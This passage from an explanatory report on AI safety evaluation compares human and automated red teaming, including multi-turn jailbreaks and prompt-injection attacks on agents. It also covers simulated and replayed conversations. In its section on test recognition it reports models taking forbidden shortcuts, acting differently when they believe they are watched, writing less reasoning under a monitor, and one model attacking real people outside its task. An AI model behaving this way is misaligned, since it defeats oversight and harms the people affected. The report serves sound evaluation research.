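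| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | 0% (developers' own tests) |

The study is best known for showing that people achieved attack success rates above 70% against defences with single-digit automated rates, but this was true only of LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded about 52% of the time against RR, and automated attacks already often succeeded against DERTA. The human and automated figures for CYGNET are not directly comparable, because its developers ran the automated attacks themselves and may have set up the model differently.

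Human attackers could hold a conversation of any length, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes apiece, and the automated attacks ran with their default settings. Two of the six automated attacks had the advantage of access to the model's internal weights.

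The scoring also differed, but the difference lowered the human figures. A human jailbreak counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a second person and finally GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a filter, all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had already accepted. An automated jailbreak needed approval only from GPT-4o and one person.

Other experiments have examined how much extra turns matter when a program does all the attacking. The attacking program in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded in 35% of cases with one turn and 86% with five. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time, so the extra tries could account for the whole increase. In practice, separate tries would probably do somewhat worse than 88%, because a difficult request tends to fail every time, so the conversation itself may also have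 some effect.

*MultiBreak* (2026) better separates the effect of additional turns from the effect of retries. Each attack got one attempt, and multi-turn attacks still worked more often than single messages. But the researchers had grouped the conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak needed, so the comparison may favour conversations already known to work. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method can beat another because it writes better prompts, decides better when to retry or change direction, or has a larger search budget.

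The Scale study therefore shows that its single-message programs were a poor substitute for people who could send several messages. It can't show whether people would have beaten a program with the same number of turns, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that human red teaming is superior.

### Users who chose to automate

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on Crucible, a public practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. Most challenges asked users to extract protected information from a language model. The rates of 69.5% and 47.6% are shares of user-challenge pairs, each covering all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

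The researchers had to infer from activity logs which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models to label the less obvious ones. The number of requests was therefore part of how they defined automation.

Automated red teaming solved a larger share of challenges, while people working by hand needed far fewer attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the data. The numbers fit almost exactly if each average instead covers one user's attempts at one challenge. In that case, automated users made about 680 attempts for every challenge they solved, and manual users about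 17.

Users also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues suspect that users automated mainly on difficult challenges, which could distort the comparison. I checked this roughly using the published results for each challenge. If users who worked manually had faced the same mix of challenges as those who automated, their success rate would have been about 48%, compared with the actual 47.6%. The choice of challenges therefore explains hardly any of the 22-point gap.

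Differences between the people who use each method could explain much more of the gap in results. Someone who writes a program to attack a model is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor, and might also have done better by hand. Only an experiment that randomly assigned users to a method could separate the effect of automation from the ability of the people who use it.

Of the 347 pairs in the "automated" group, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the fully automated ones 76.9%. Some users may have turned to a second method only after the first had failed, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement made automation worse.

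### Hundreds of people against one program

Nasr and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by having both people and a search program attack AI agents in the same 29 scenarios, with the same defences and underlying models. The program used a language model to improve its earlier attempts and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

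The human figure reflects the best result from a large group, since more than 500 people entered the competition, although not all of them tried every scenario. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success in a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeded. The program ran only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues think several fresh starts would have improved its score considerably.

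Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. Even these individual scores are rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Averaging over all submissions would have made human red teamers look weak. In 23 of the 30 combinations of model and defence for which Nasr and colleagues list competition results, fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

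### A trained attacker with access to its target

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much stronger program than those in the earlier studies. It learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time, and its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI tested it on an internal copy of the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

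The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the 71-point gap. In its experiment, programs replaced the human-written attacks in the scenarios with new ones. GPT-5.5, which had no special attack training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and the GPT-Red model did better still. Access to the target therefore explains part of the lead over people, and GPT-Red's training adds to it.

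People in the original competition could also test their attacks, but they received less information than GPT-Red. They saw the agent's response, but got a verdict only when they submitted an attack. GPT-Red's testing tool could return a full record of the target's actions, the probabilities the target assigned to its own output, and feedback from judge models. The participants also divided their time among 13 models as they liked, whereas GPT-Red concentrated on one.

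OpenAI's 13% is a different measure from the 12.8% of all competition submissions that succeeded, which covers all 13 models. OpenAI's figure also can't be a success rate per attempt, because it is well above the 8.5% of attempts that succeeded against the most vulnerable model in the competition. Comparing GPT-Red's 84% with a rate per attempt would exaggerate an already large difference.

### When a comparison of success rates is meaningful

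Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, like a survival rate in a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one, that would not show that the new drug is better. In red teaming, this kind of mismatch is easy to overlook because both numbers are called the attack success rate.

They argue that a comparison is sound if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities, if known exactly, would support the conclusion. To check this, the evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, what resources and information they have, and how several tries combine into one result. Measurement validity means that the observed rates accurately estimate the underlying quantities.

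None of the four studies can show that people or programs are better red-teamers in general, because the attackers had different numbers of turns, tries or competitors. This would be a problem even if every percentage were accurate. The studies can still support claims about the models. For example, the human results alone show that the defences in the Scale study could not withstand half an hour of skilled conversation. An evaluator needs a fair comparison between people and programs only when deciding whether one can replace the other.

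Measurement validity depends largely on the scorer. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the scorer recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The rate it reports will be, on average,

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks by people and by programs both have a true success rate of 50%, and the scorer is right about 80% of the answers in each group. If it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes in one group, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% in the other, it reports 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these figures to show how a scorer that is equally accurate on two models can report a difference that doesn't exist, and they warn that the same can happen with two attack methods. For example, some programs produce unnatural text that can provoke confused answers,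 which a scorer may mistake for harmful ones.

Such errors can be large. In the Scale study, human reviewers rejected 166 of the 630 answers to automated attacks that GPT-4o had marked as harmful. Without this check, the study would have counted 36% more answers to automated attacks as harmful. Comparing scorers on one set of benchmark answers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, would not reveal an error that occurs mainly with one kind of attacker.

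The attack goals can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the policy in force at the time, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. Getting a model to answer a harmless prompt does not reveal a safety failure, and a program that works through the whole list will record more of these false successes than a person who picks goals that seem worthwhile.

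### What each finds that the other misses

People can question the limits of the test. Wallace and colleagues note that their result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every case, since people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never considers. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy completely new to the literature or the internet among the many their search program tried. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also reported that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red seems to have reduced this problem, because Wallace and colleagues report varied attacks even within a single scenario.

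Automated attacks can also mislead evaluators about which harms or models need attention. In the Scale study, automated attacks had more difficulty than people in eliciting harassment and bullying. People broke CYGNET more often than RR (70% against 52%), yet CYGNET looked safer under automated attack, though its automated results come from a different test. A buyer relying on the automated results would have chosen CYGNET, the defence that did worse against people.

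The main advantage of programs is that they can keep trying long after most people would have given up. One automated session on Crucible succeeded on its 614th attempt. On a challenge called "deeptweak", nine of the roughly 16 users who automated their attacks succeeded, while none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand did. The numbers are small and the users chose their own methods, but an all-human red team would probably miss some faults that take hundreds of tries to find.

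Programs can also start a new search whenever the model changes. When OpenAI reran the human-written competition attacks against its newer GPT-5.6, none worked, but GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time in the same kind of scenario. The failure of old human attacks is therefore poor evidence that a new search would fail. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate shows resistance to that attacker, and a different one might succeed more often.

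A program's results on one kind of task may not carry over to another. GPT-Red's 84% is for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, and Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. Getting a chat assistant to help with fraud involves requesting forbidden content, often over several turns. The invented company therefore has no reason to assume that even a very strong automated attacker could replace its human red team.

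### What to record

According to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), red teaming has no standard way to measure success. An evaluator who wants to compare people with programs has to choose one before the test begins, give both sides the same goals and the same version of the model, and record:

- how many people or separate program runs worked on each goal, and how experienced the people were;
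- whether the people used scripts, and whether they chose to or the evaluator told them to;
- the tries, turns, hours and money spent on each campaign, and the rule for stopping;
- what the attacker saw after each try, such as the answer alone, a score or the model's internal probabilities;
- whether the attacker developed its attacks on this model or brought them from another one, and whether the developer had trained the model against that attacker;
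- every try and its verdict, including the failures;
- the scorer's error rates, measured separately on human and automated transcripts by reviewers who don't know which are which.

The full log of tries matters most because anyone can use it to recalculate the results under a different counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that nobody can correct a mismatched comparison afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. With the log, the evaluator can report the share of goals each side had achieved after one, ten and 100 tries.

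The number of tries alone is not a fair measure of effort, because a program can make hundreds in the time a person makes a few, and each costs very little. Nasr and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to comparing the two, so the evaluator should also plot success against working time and cost. If people succeed more per try but the program succeeds more per dollar, the evaluator should report both results, because they answer different practical questions.

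The invented company recorded that its human red-teamers had up to two days each, but its table doesn't show how many tries or turns the program had in its ten campaigns. The company therefore can't tell from the results of 40% and 0% whether the program was too weak or had too few tries or turns. The human campaigns also tested the claim about determined misuse directly, while the automated campaigns are relevant to it only to the extent that the program can do what a skilled person could do, including with any attack software that person might use.

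## How simulated conversations differ from fixed prompts and from real use

The invented company allows at most one harmful conversation in 100 in ordinary use. Its most direct evidence is a set of 300 simulated dialogues, four of which contained a harmful answer. That result estimates the rate on the website only if the simulation resembles real use. The choices of the people who build the simulation determine how closely it does.

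### Building a simulated conversation

The designer starts with a persona and a goal. For the public assistant, an ordinary user might be a retired man who has received a suspicious text message and wants to know how the trick works. A hostile user might be a trader who wants customers to pay for goods that don't exist. Whether the model passes can depend on how many dialogues each persona gets.

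A language model then plays the user. Anthropic uses the same older model in this role for every model it tests. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, instead had each tested model play its own adversary, so that both sides were equally capable. Self-play makes the tested models hard to compare, since one may score worse just because its adversary was more skilful.

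The simulation also needs a stopping rule. It can end after a fixed number of turns, when the simulated user succeeds or gives up, or at the first harmful answer. If it stops at the first harmful answer, later turns come only from dialogues with no harmful answer so far. If it continues, one harmful answer can lead to several more. Some simulations can return to an earlier point and try a different message, which gives one dialogue several branches. The evaluator then has to decide whether a harmful answer on any branch counts, or only one on the last branch.

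Finally, the scorer can mark each answer or the dialogue as a whole. If one of ten answers is harmful, 90% of the answers pass but the dialogue fails. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, combine the two approaches in a reward for training models:

reward = *λ* × lowest score + (1 − *λ*) × average score.

If nine answers score 1, one scores 0 and *λ* is 0.5, the reward is 0.45, while the plain average is 0.9. A dialogue is selected for training only if every answer is safe enough and the average answer is helpful enough. It makes sense to treat safety and helpfulness differently in testing too, because nine good answers don't undo the harm of a tenth that explains how to empty someone's bank account.

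### From a rate per answer to a rate per dialogue

The arithmetic for repeated attempts also applies to the answers in a dialogue. If each answer independently has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the share of dialogues with at least one harmful answer grows with their length:

| Answers in the dialogue | Dialogues with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
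| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% |

The same model would just meet the company's limit of 1 in 100 if all conversations had two answers, but its rate would be more than nine times the limit if they all had 20. A rate per conversation is therefore incomplete without the length of the conversations.

Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a scorer wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still fail 9.5% of its 20-turn dialogues. A scorer that is accurate enough for single prompts may therefore be too inaccurate for long conversations, so people should read every dialogue that failed because of one answer.

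The rate per dialogue is lower than in the table if the harmful answers cluster in a few dialogues. If the risk rises as a conversation goes on, a test with short dialogues will underestimate the rate in long ones.

### The same models with single prompts and with dialogues

Salmani and Lewis found that risk rose steeply when the simulated user was hostile. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. In the short version of the test, the model and its simulated user each wrote two alternative messages at every step, producing a tree of 2,048 paths with six answers each. The researchers built ten trees for each model and request. In the long version, they ran 2,500 separate conversations per model and request, each with 51 answers. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard, marked every answer as safe or unsafe.

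| Model | Request | Safe at the 1st answer | At the 6th | At the 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates per answer, and the conversations continued after an unsafe answer. The share of conversations that stayed safe throughout can't be higher than the lowest figure in each row, and may be much lower.

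The share of safe answers began to fall at about the second answer. It kept falling as the simulated user became milder, even after roughly 15 to 20 answers, when the classifier rated around half or more of the user's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that the model was responding to the earlier conversation, including its own concessions, and not only to the latest message. They add that a message that looks harmless by itself can still serve the original goal, so the classifier may have missed some of the pressure.

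The decline is too large and consistent to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain. Each tree starts with two answers, so ten trees give only 20 first answers per model and request. A rate of 85% is therefore 17 out of 20, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 97%. The experiment also used only two requests and one classifier, so it can't show how fast safety declines on other subjects, such as fraud.

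Hu and colleagues report a similar gap for models that read images as well as text. Before extra safety training, the smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models had an average safety score of 48.30 out of 100 on five single-turn benchmarks and 12.55 on dialogues averaging about six turns. The larger model scored 56.21 and 24.66. After training on adaptive multi-turn attacks, the larger model scored 87.89 on single turns and 64.89 on dialogues, so a gap of 23 points remained.

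Those two sets of tests differ in more than conversation length. The researchers converted four existing benchmarks into dialogues, added a fifth set of their own, and filtered the dialogues with rules they didn't apply to the single prompts. The dialogue score also counts only turns that reach a threshold for both safety and helpfulness. Some of the gap may therefore come from harder material or stricter scoring, as with Anthropic's self-harm results.

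Most of this evidence comes from simulated users who want something harmful. It is relevant to the company's claim about determined misuse, and it is a good reason to doubt that a clean benchmark result shows how the model will behave with a persistent user. It doesn't show that a long conversation with the retired man becomes risky nearly as quickly.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. In about 67% of them, the user wrote no more than two messages. By contrast, the simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's long experiment wrote 50 follow-ups to the opening request, whatever answers it got. A few real people are that persistent, but a rate measured on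 50 follow-ups is a poor guide to what happens to everyone else.

A simulated user can also drift from its role. The adversary in that experiment had a fixed harmful goal, yet its messages became milder on the whole. It may have been applying pressure indirectly, or the model playing it may have partly lost track of its task. An impatient person might have become blunter or left. A model trained to avoid harmful content may also play a fraudster with less conviction than a real one would have, making the tested model look safer. Or it may persist with a fluency that few people have, making the tested model look worse.

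To check directly whether simulated users behave like people, the company could give volunteers and the simulated user the same personas and goals, assigned at random, and the same version of the assistant. Scorers would then read the transcripts without knowing which users were human. Comparing only the harm rates would require a large sample. If the rate were 1.3% with simulated users and 2.6% with people, the company would need about 1,700 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would learn more from a small sample by also comparing how long the users' messages are, how soon they reveal their purpose, what they do after a refusal and when they stop.

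A simulation may rank models correctly even if its users are unrealistic. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers write the next answer in 10,000 WildChat conversations, and asked an OpenAI model to judge whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for high-stakes misbehaviour. The two rankings correlated at 0.973 and put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order.

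The agreement between brief everyday chats and elaborate artificial ones is surprisingly close, but release dates could explain it. Both scores tended to improve with newer models, and two measures that follow release dates will produce similar rankings even if they measure different things. The researchers also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from the models' release dates. They suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, in which case Petri's overall score is less specific to high-stakes behaviour than its scenarios would lead one to expect. The agreement is also only in rank order, so it can't be used to convert a simulated rate into a rate in real use.

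### Replaying the openings of real conversations

Developers can avoid inventing users by starting from what people have already written. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message and has the new model write the next answer. A scorer counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in these answers, which gives a forecast for real use. After release, OpenAI applies the same scorer to real traffic to check the forecast.

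The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It mainly compared the replay with "Challenging Prompts", a fixed set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The fixed prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These percentages are rough because they are based on a few dozen cases at most, but they suggest that changes in a benchmark of hard prompts are a poor forecast of changes in real use.

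The replay compared much less favorably with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. It had more of an advantage where rates had changed, and those cases are the most important for a safety test to catch. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least a factor of 1.5.

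Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses what looks like a web search to do a calculation. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay's technical environment, especially its tools, and that of the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5.

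Replays are particularly weak at detecting harms that develop over several turns, because the recorded user was replying to the old model. If the new model gives away a little more at each step, a real user could respond by asking for things the recorded user never did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. Their rate is also measured per answer, so the company would have to convert it before comparing it with a limit set per conversation.

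The company has no earlier assistant and so no traffic of its own. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether an outsider could use WildChat instead, and found that its predictions for three recent models were off by a factor of about three on average, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11. If a WildChat replay gave the company a harm rate of 0.2%, the real rate could be 2%. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks than for other misbehaviour, because people in 2023 rarely used chatbots that way.

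### When a simulated rate can stand for a rate in use

The mix of simulated users has to match the mix of real ones, or the evaluator has to correct for the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company divided its 300 dialogues equally among three kinds of user, and that a survey of similar services showed how common each kind is among people who raise a subject related to fraud.

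| Kind of user | Dialogues | Harmful | Share of real fraud-related conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to recognise or report a scam | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Makes an ambiguous request | 100 | 1 | 8% |
| Wants help with fraud and persists | 100 | 3 | 2% |

Weighting each group's rate by its share gives

0.90 × 0% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.02 × 3% = 0.14%.

The estimate falls from 1.3% to well under the limit of 1%. Yet the company can't be confident that the model meets the limit, because it tested the largest group of users with only 100 dialogues. The 95% upper bound for that group is about 3%, and since the group makes up 90% of traffic, it could add up to 2.7% to the overall rate. Lowering the group's bound to 1% would take about 300 clean dialogues with these users. The company instead ran two-thirds of its dialogues with users who make up a tenth of the traffic, which is reasonable for finding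 faults but inefficient for estimating a rate in ordinary use.

Dialogue length needs the same treatment. If most visitors leave after two answers and the simulation always runs to ten, the company should compare harm rates at each turn and weight them by how many real conversations get that far.

The simulation also has to use the same assistant that the public will use, with the same system prompt, filters and tools. The claude.ai system prompt greatly changed Anthropic's self-harm results, and tools caused OpenAI's largest forecasting errors. Even then, the simulated rate remains a forecast until the company checks it against real conversations. Before launch, the company can come closest to such a check by simulating an existing product whose real rate has already been measured and comparing the two rates.

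### Models that recognise a test

Fixed prompts, simulated conversations and red teaming will all overstate a model's safety if the model notices that it is being tested and becomes more cautious. It could notice because well-known benchmark prompts circulate publicly, because simulated users follow a specification, or because red-teamers ask for things that few customers want. If this happens, agreement between the three methods is less reassuring than it looks, and running more tests would reduce the random error but not this bias.

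Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its testing of new models before release in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. But a model may consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how inaccurate the test results are.

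#### Evidence that recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behaviour by changing those beliefs and keeping the task the same. In a 2025 study of training against scheming, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, they edited the models' written reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the thought that this was a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. The training had made the models mention tests more often, so part of its apparent success may have come from models recognising the test.

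A small experiment on newer models suggests a similar effect in one of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a forbidden shortcut, and sometimes added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line is also far more obvious than the clues in a normal test.

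Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose substantially lowered it.

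This may explain the mixed findings. A model that interprets the test as being about safety has a reason to be careful, while one that interprets it as being about skill may treat a restriction as part of the puzzle. The line in peralice's experiment revealed both that the model was being tested and that the benchmark measured behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, cites a similar finding by Google DeepMind researchers that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a challenge to its abilities.

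A model's belief that nothing is real is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour in a test. AISI studied this after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

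#### What remains unknown

Nobody can yet give a general correction for this effect, because its direction depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test. Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states to look for choices shaped by awareness of a test, and found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much, which is what someone judging the model needs to know.

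A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it has recognised. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of measurement methods, mentions a Mythos model that behaved as if it knew about a test but did not mention this in its reasoning. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that a monitor is watching. An evaluator who searches transcripts for words like "test" will therefore get only a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised one.

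Most of these experiments also test agents carrying out tasks. They don't show how recognition affects a chat assistant asked to write a fraudulent email, or whether the effect is as large for a benchmark prompt as for a two-day campaign by human red teamers.

The company can at least calculate how much it would matter. Let *w* be the share of simulated dialogues in which the model recognises a test, and *k* the factor by which recognition multiplies its harm rate. If real conversations never look like tests, the rate in use is

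observed rate / (1 − *w* + *w* × *k*).

If the model recognises half the dialogues as simulated and recognition halves the harm rate, the observed 1.3% corresponds to 1.8% in real use. If recognition instead doubles the harm rate, the observed 1.3% corresponds to 0.9%, which is within the limit. If the model recognises 96% of the dialogues, the two figures become 2.6% and 0.7%.

To estimate *k*, the company could tell the model in a random half of the dialogues that it is in a safety test, and compare the harm rates. A large difference would be informative, but no difference would be ambiguous. Knowing about a test may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised the other dialogues as tests without being told, which becomes more likely as models approach the 96% that AISI observed.

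Another approach is to remove the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This makes replays particularly useful for checking whether a clean benchmark result holds in ordinary use. They are little help with determined misuse, because a red-teamer's persistence may itself reveal the test, and removing it would weaken the attack.

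## Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two safety tests disagree, the cause may be chance, a lenient scorer, a different kind of request, a weak attacker or a model that recognised one of the tests. The right response depends on the cause. If a scorer made mistakes, the evaluators can correct them. If a model refuses harmful requests made plainly but complies with them in conversation, it has a real fault, which its good score on plain requests does not offset. Evaluators can tell these causes apart with a series of checks, the first few of which take little effort.

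### How psychologists read conflicting reports

Clinical psychologists who assess a child often ask a parent, a teacher and the child, and the answers rarely match. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, cite reviews of 119 and 341 studies that both found an average correlation of 0.28 between reports on the same child from different types of informant. At that correlation, knowing the parent's report reduces the typical error in predicting the teacher's by only 4%. Informants of the same type agree much better, with a correlation of 0.60 in the earlier, 119-study review.

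Researchers have usually treated the disagreement as error, for example by averaging the reports. De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues (2013) proposed an alternative, the Operations Triad Model, in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports*. It covers three cases:

- *Converging Operations:* the reports lead to the same conclusion.
- *Diverging Operations:* the reports differ because the child behaves differently in different settings, and each informant describes one setting correctly.
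- *Compensating Operations:* the reports differ because of a measurement fault, such as an unreliable informant or questionnaires that ask about different things.

To tell a real difference from a fault, a researcher checks that each report is reliable and valid on its own, rules out differences in method, and then tests whether the disagreement matches something observed independently. In one study, researchers watched children interact with a parent and with an unfamiliar adult. Disruptive behaviour with the parent predicted which children only the parent had reported as disruptive, while disruptive behaviour with the unfamiliar adult predicted which children only the teacher had reported. Averaging the two reports would have hidden where each child had difficulties.

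Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026) set a stricter test in *Whose School Is Safe?*, a study of 12,955 schools. If informants disagree because they see different things, each should be the best predictor of outcomes in the setting they know. Children's reports accounted for 95% of what reports from children, teachers and principals together explained about pupils' sense of belonging, but only 44% of what they explained about mathematics results. However, the three sets of reports together explained just 1% to 13% of the differences between schools, and the informants answered different questions. Children rated their own safety, while principals rated problems such as fights and intimidation.

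A model that refuses a blunt request but grants it after ten friendly messages is only partly like a child who behaves well at school but not at home. Home and school are both part of the child's life, but a benchmark may test the model in a way that nobody ever uses it. Parents and teachers report what they happen to see, while a red-teamer tries to provoke the behaviour, and one confirmed success proves that it can occur. The psychologists' evidence comes from comparing many children, but a company usually has one model to judge and, before release, no independent observations of real use to settle the disagreement.

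Evaluators can restart the same model as often as they like and change one condition each time, which psychologists cannot do with a child.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

#### 1. Do the results concern the same claim?

The evaluator compares the harm definition, users, system prompt and unit of each test. If they differ, both results may be correct, and the evaluator should report them under separate claims or convert them to one unit before going further. The harm definition needs particular care; *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how red-teaming papers apply different harm criteria and how the differences affect their results.

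#### 2. Do the uncertainty intervals overlap?

If the 95% intervals don't overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If they overlap, chance may explain it, but the evaluator should still test the difference directly, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. If the intervals overlap and are very wide, the tests were too small to show whether their results disagree.

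#### 3. Does the gap survive a single scorer and human readers?

Rescoring the transcripts needs no new answers from the model. If the gap disappears when one scorer marks them all, differences between the original scorers caused it. Individual verdicts are especially unreliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated safety judges had similar average trends, but their agreement on Cohen's kappa was only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scoring errors can therefore affect a result based on four harmful dialogues much more than one based on 400.

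If the gap remains, the shared scorer may still make more mistakes on one kind of transcript. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model whose unusual safe behaviour two different judges often mistook for harm. People should therefore read a sample from each test, with passes and failures mixed and the scorer's verdicts hidden. If they read only the failures, they will miss any harmful responses the scorer passed, so their corrections can only lower the harm rate.

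A human sample can also help recalibrate automated scorers. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, applied 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between interviewees explained 10.5%. In an exploratory analysis, recalibrating the scorers with 40 labelled cases halved their disagreement, but they still reached different decisions for about one person in five.

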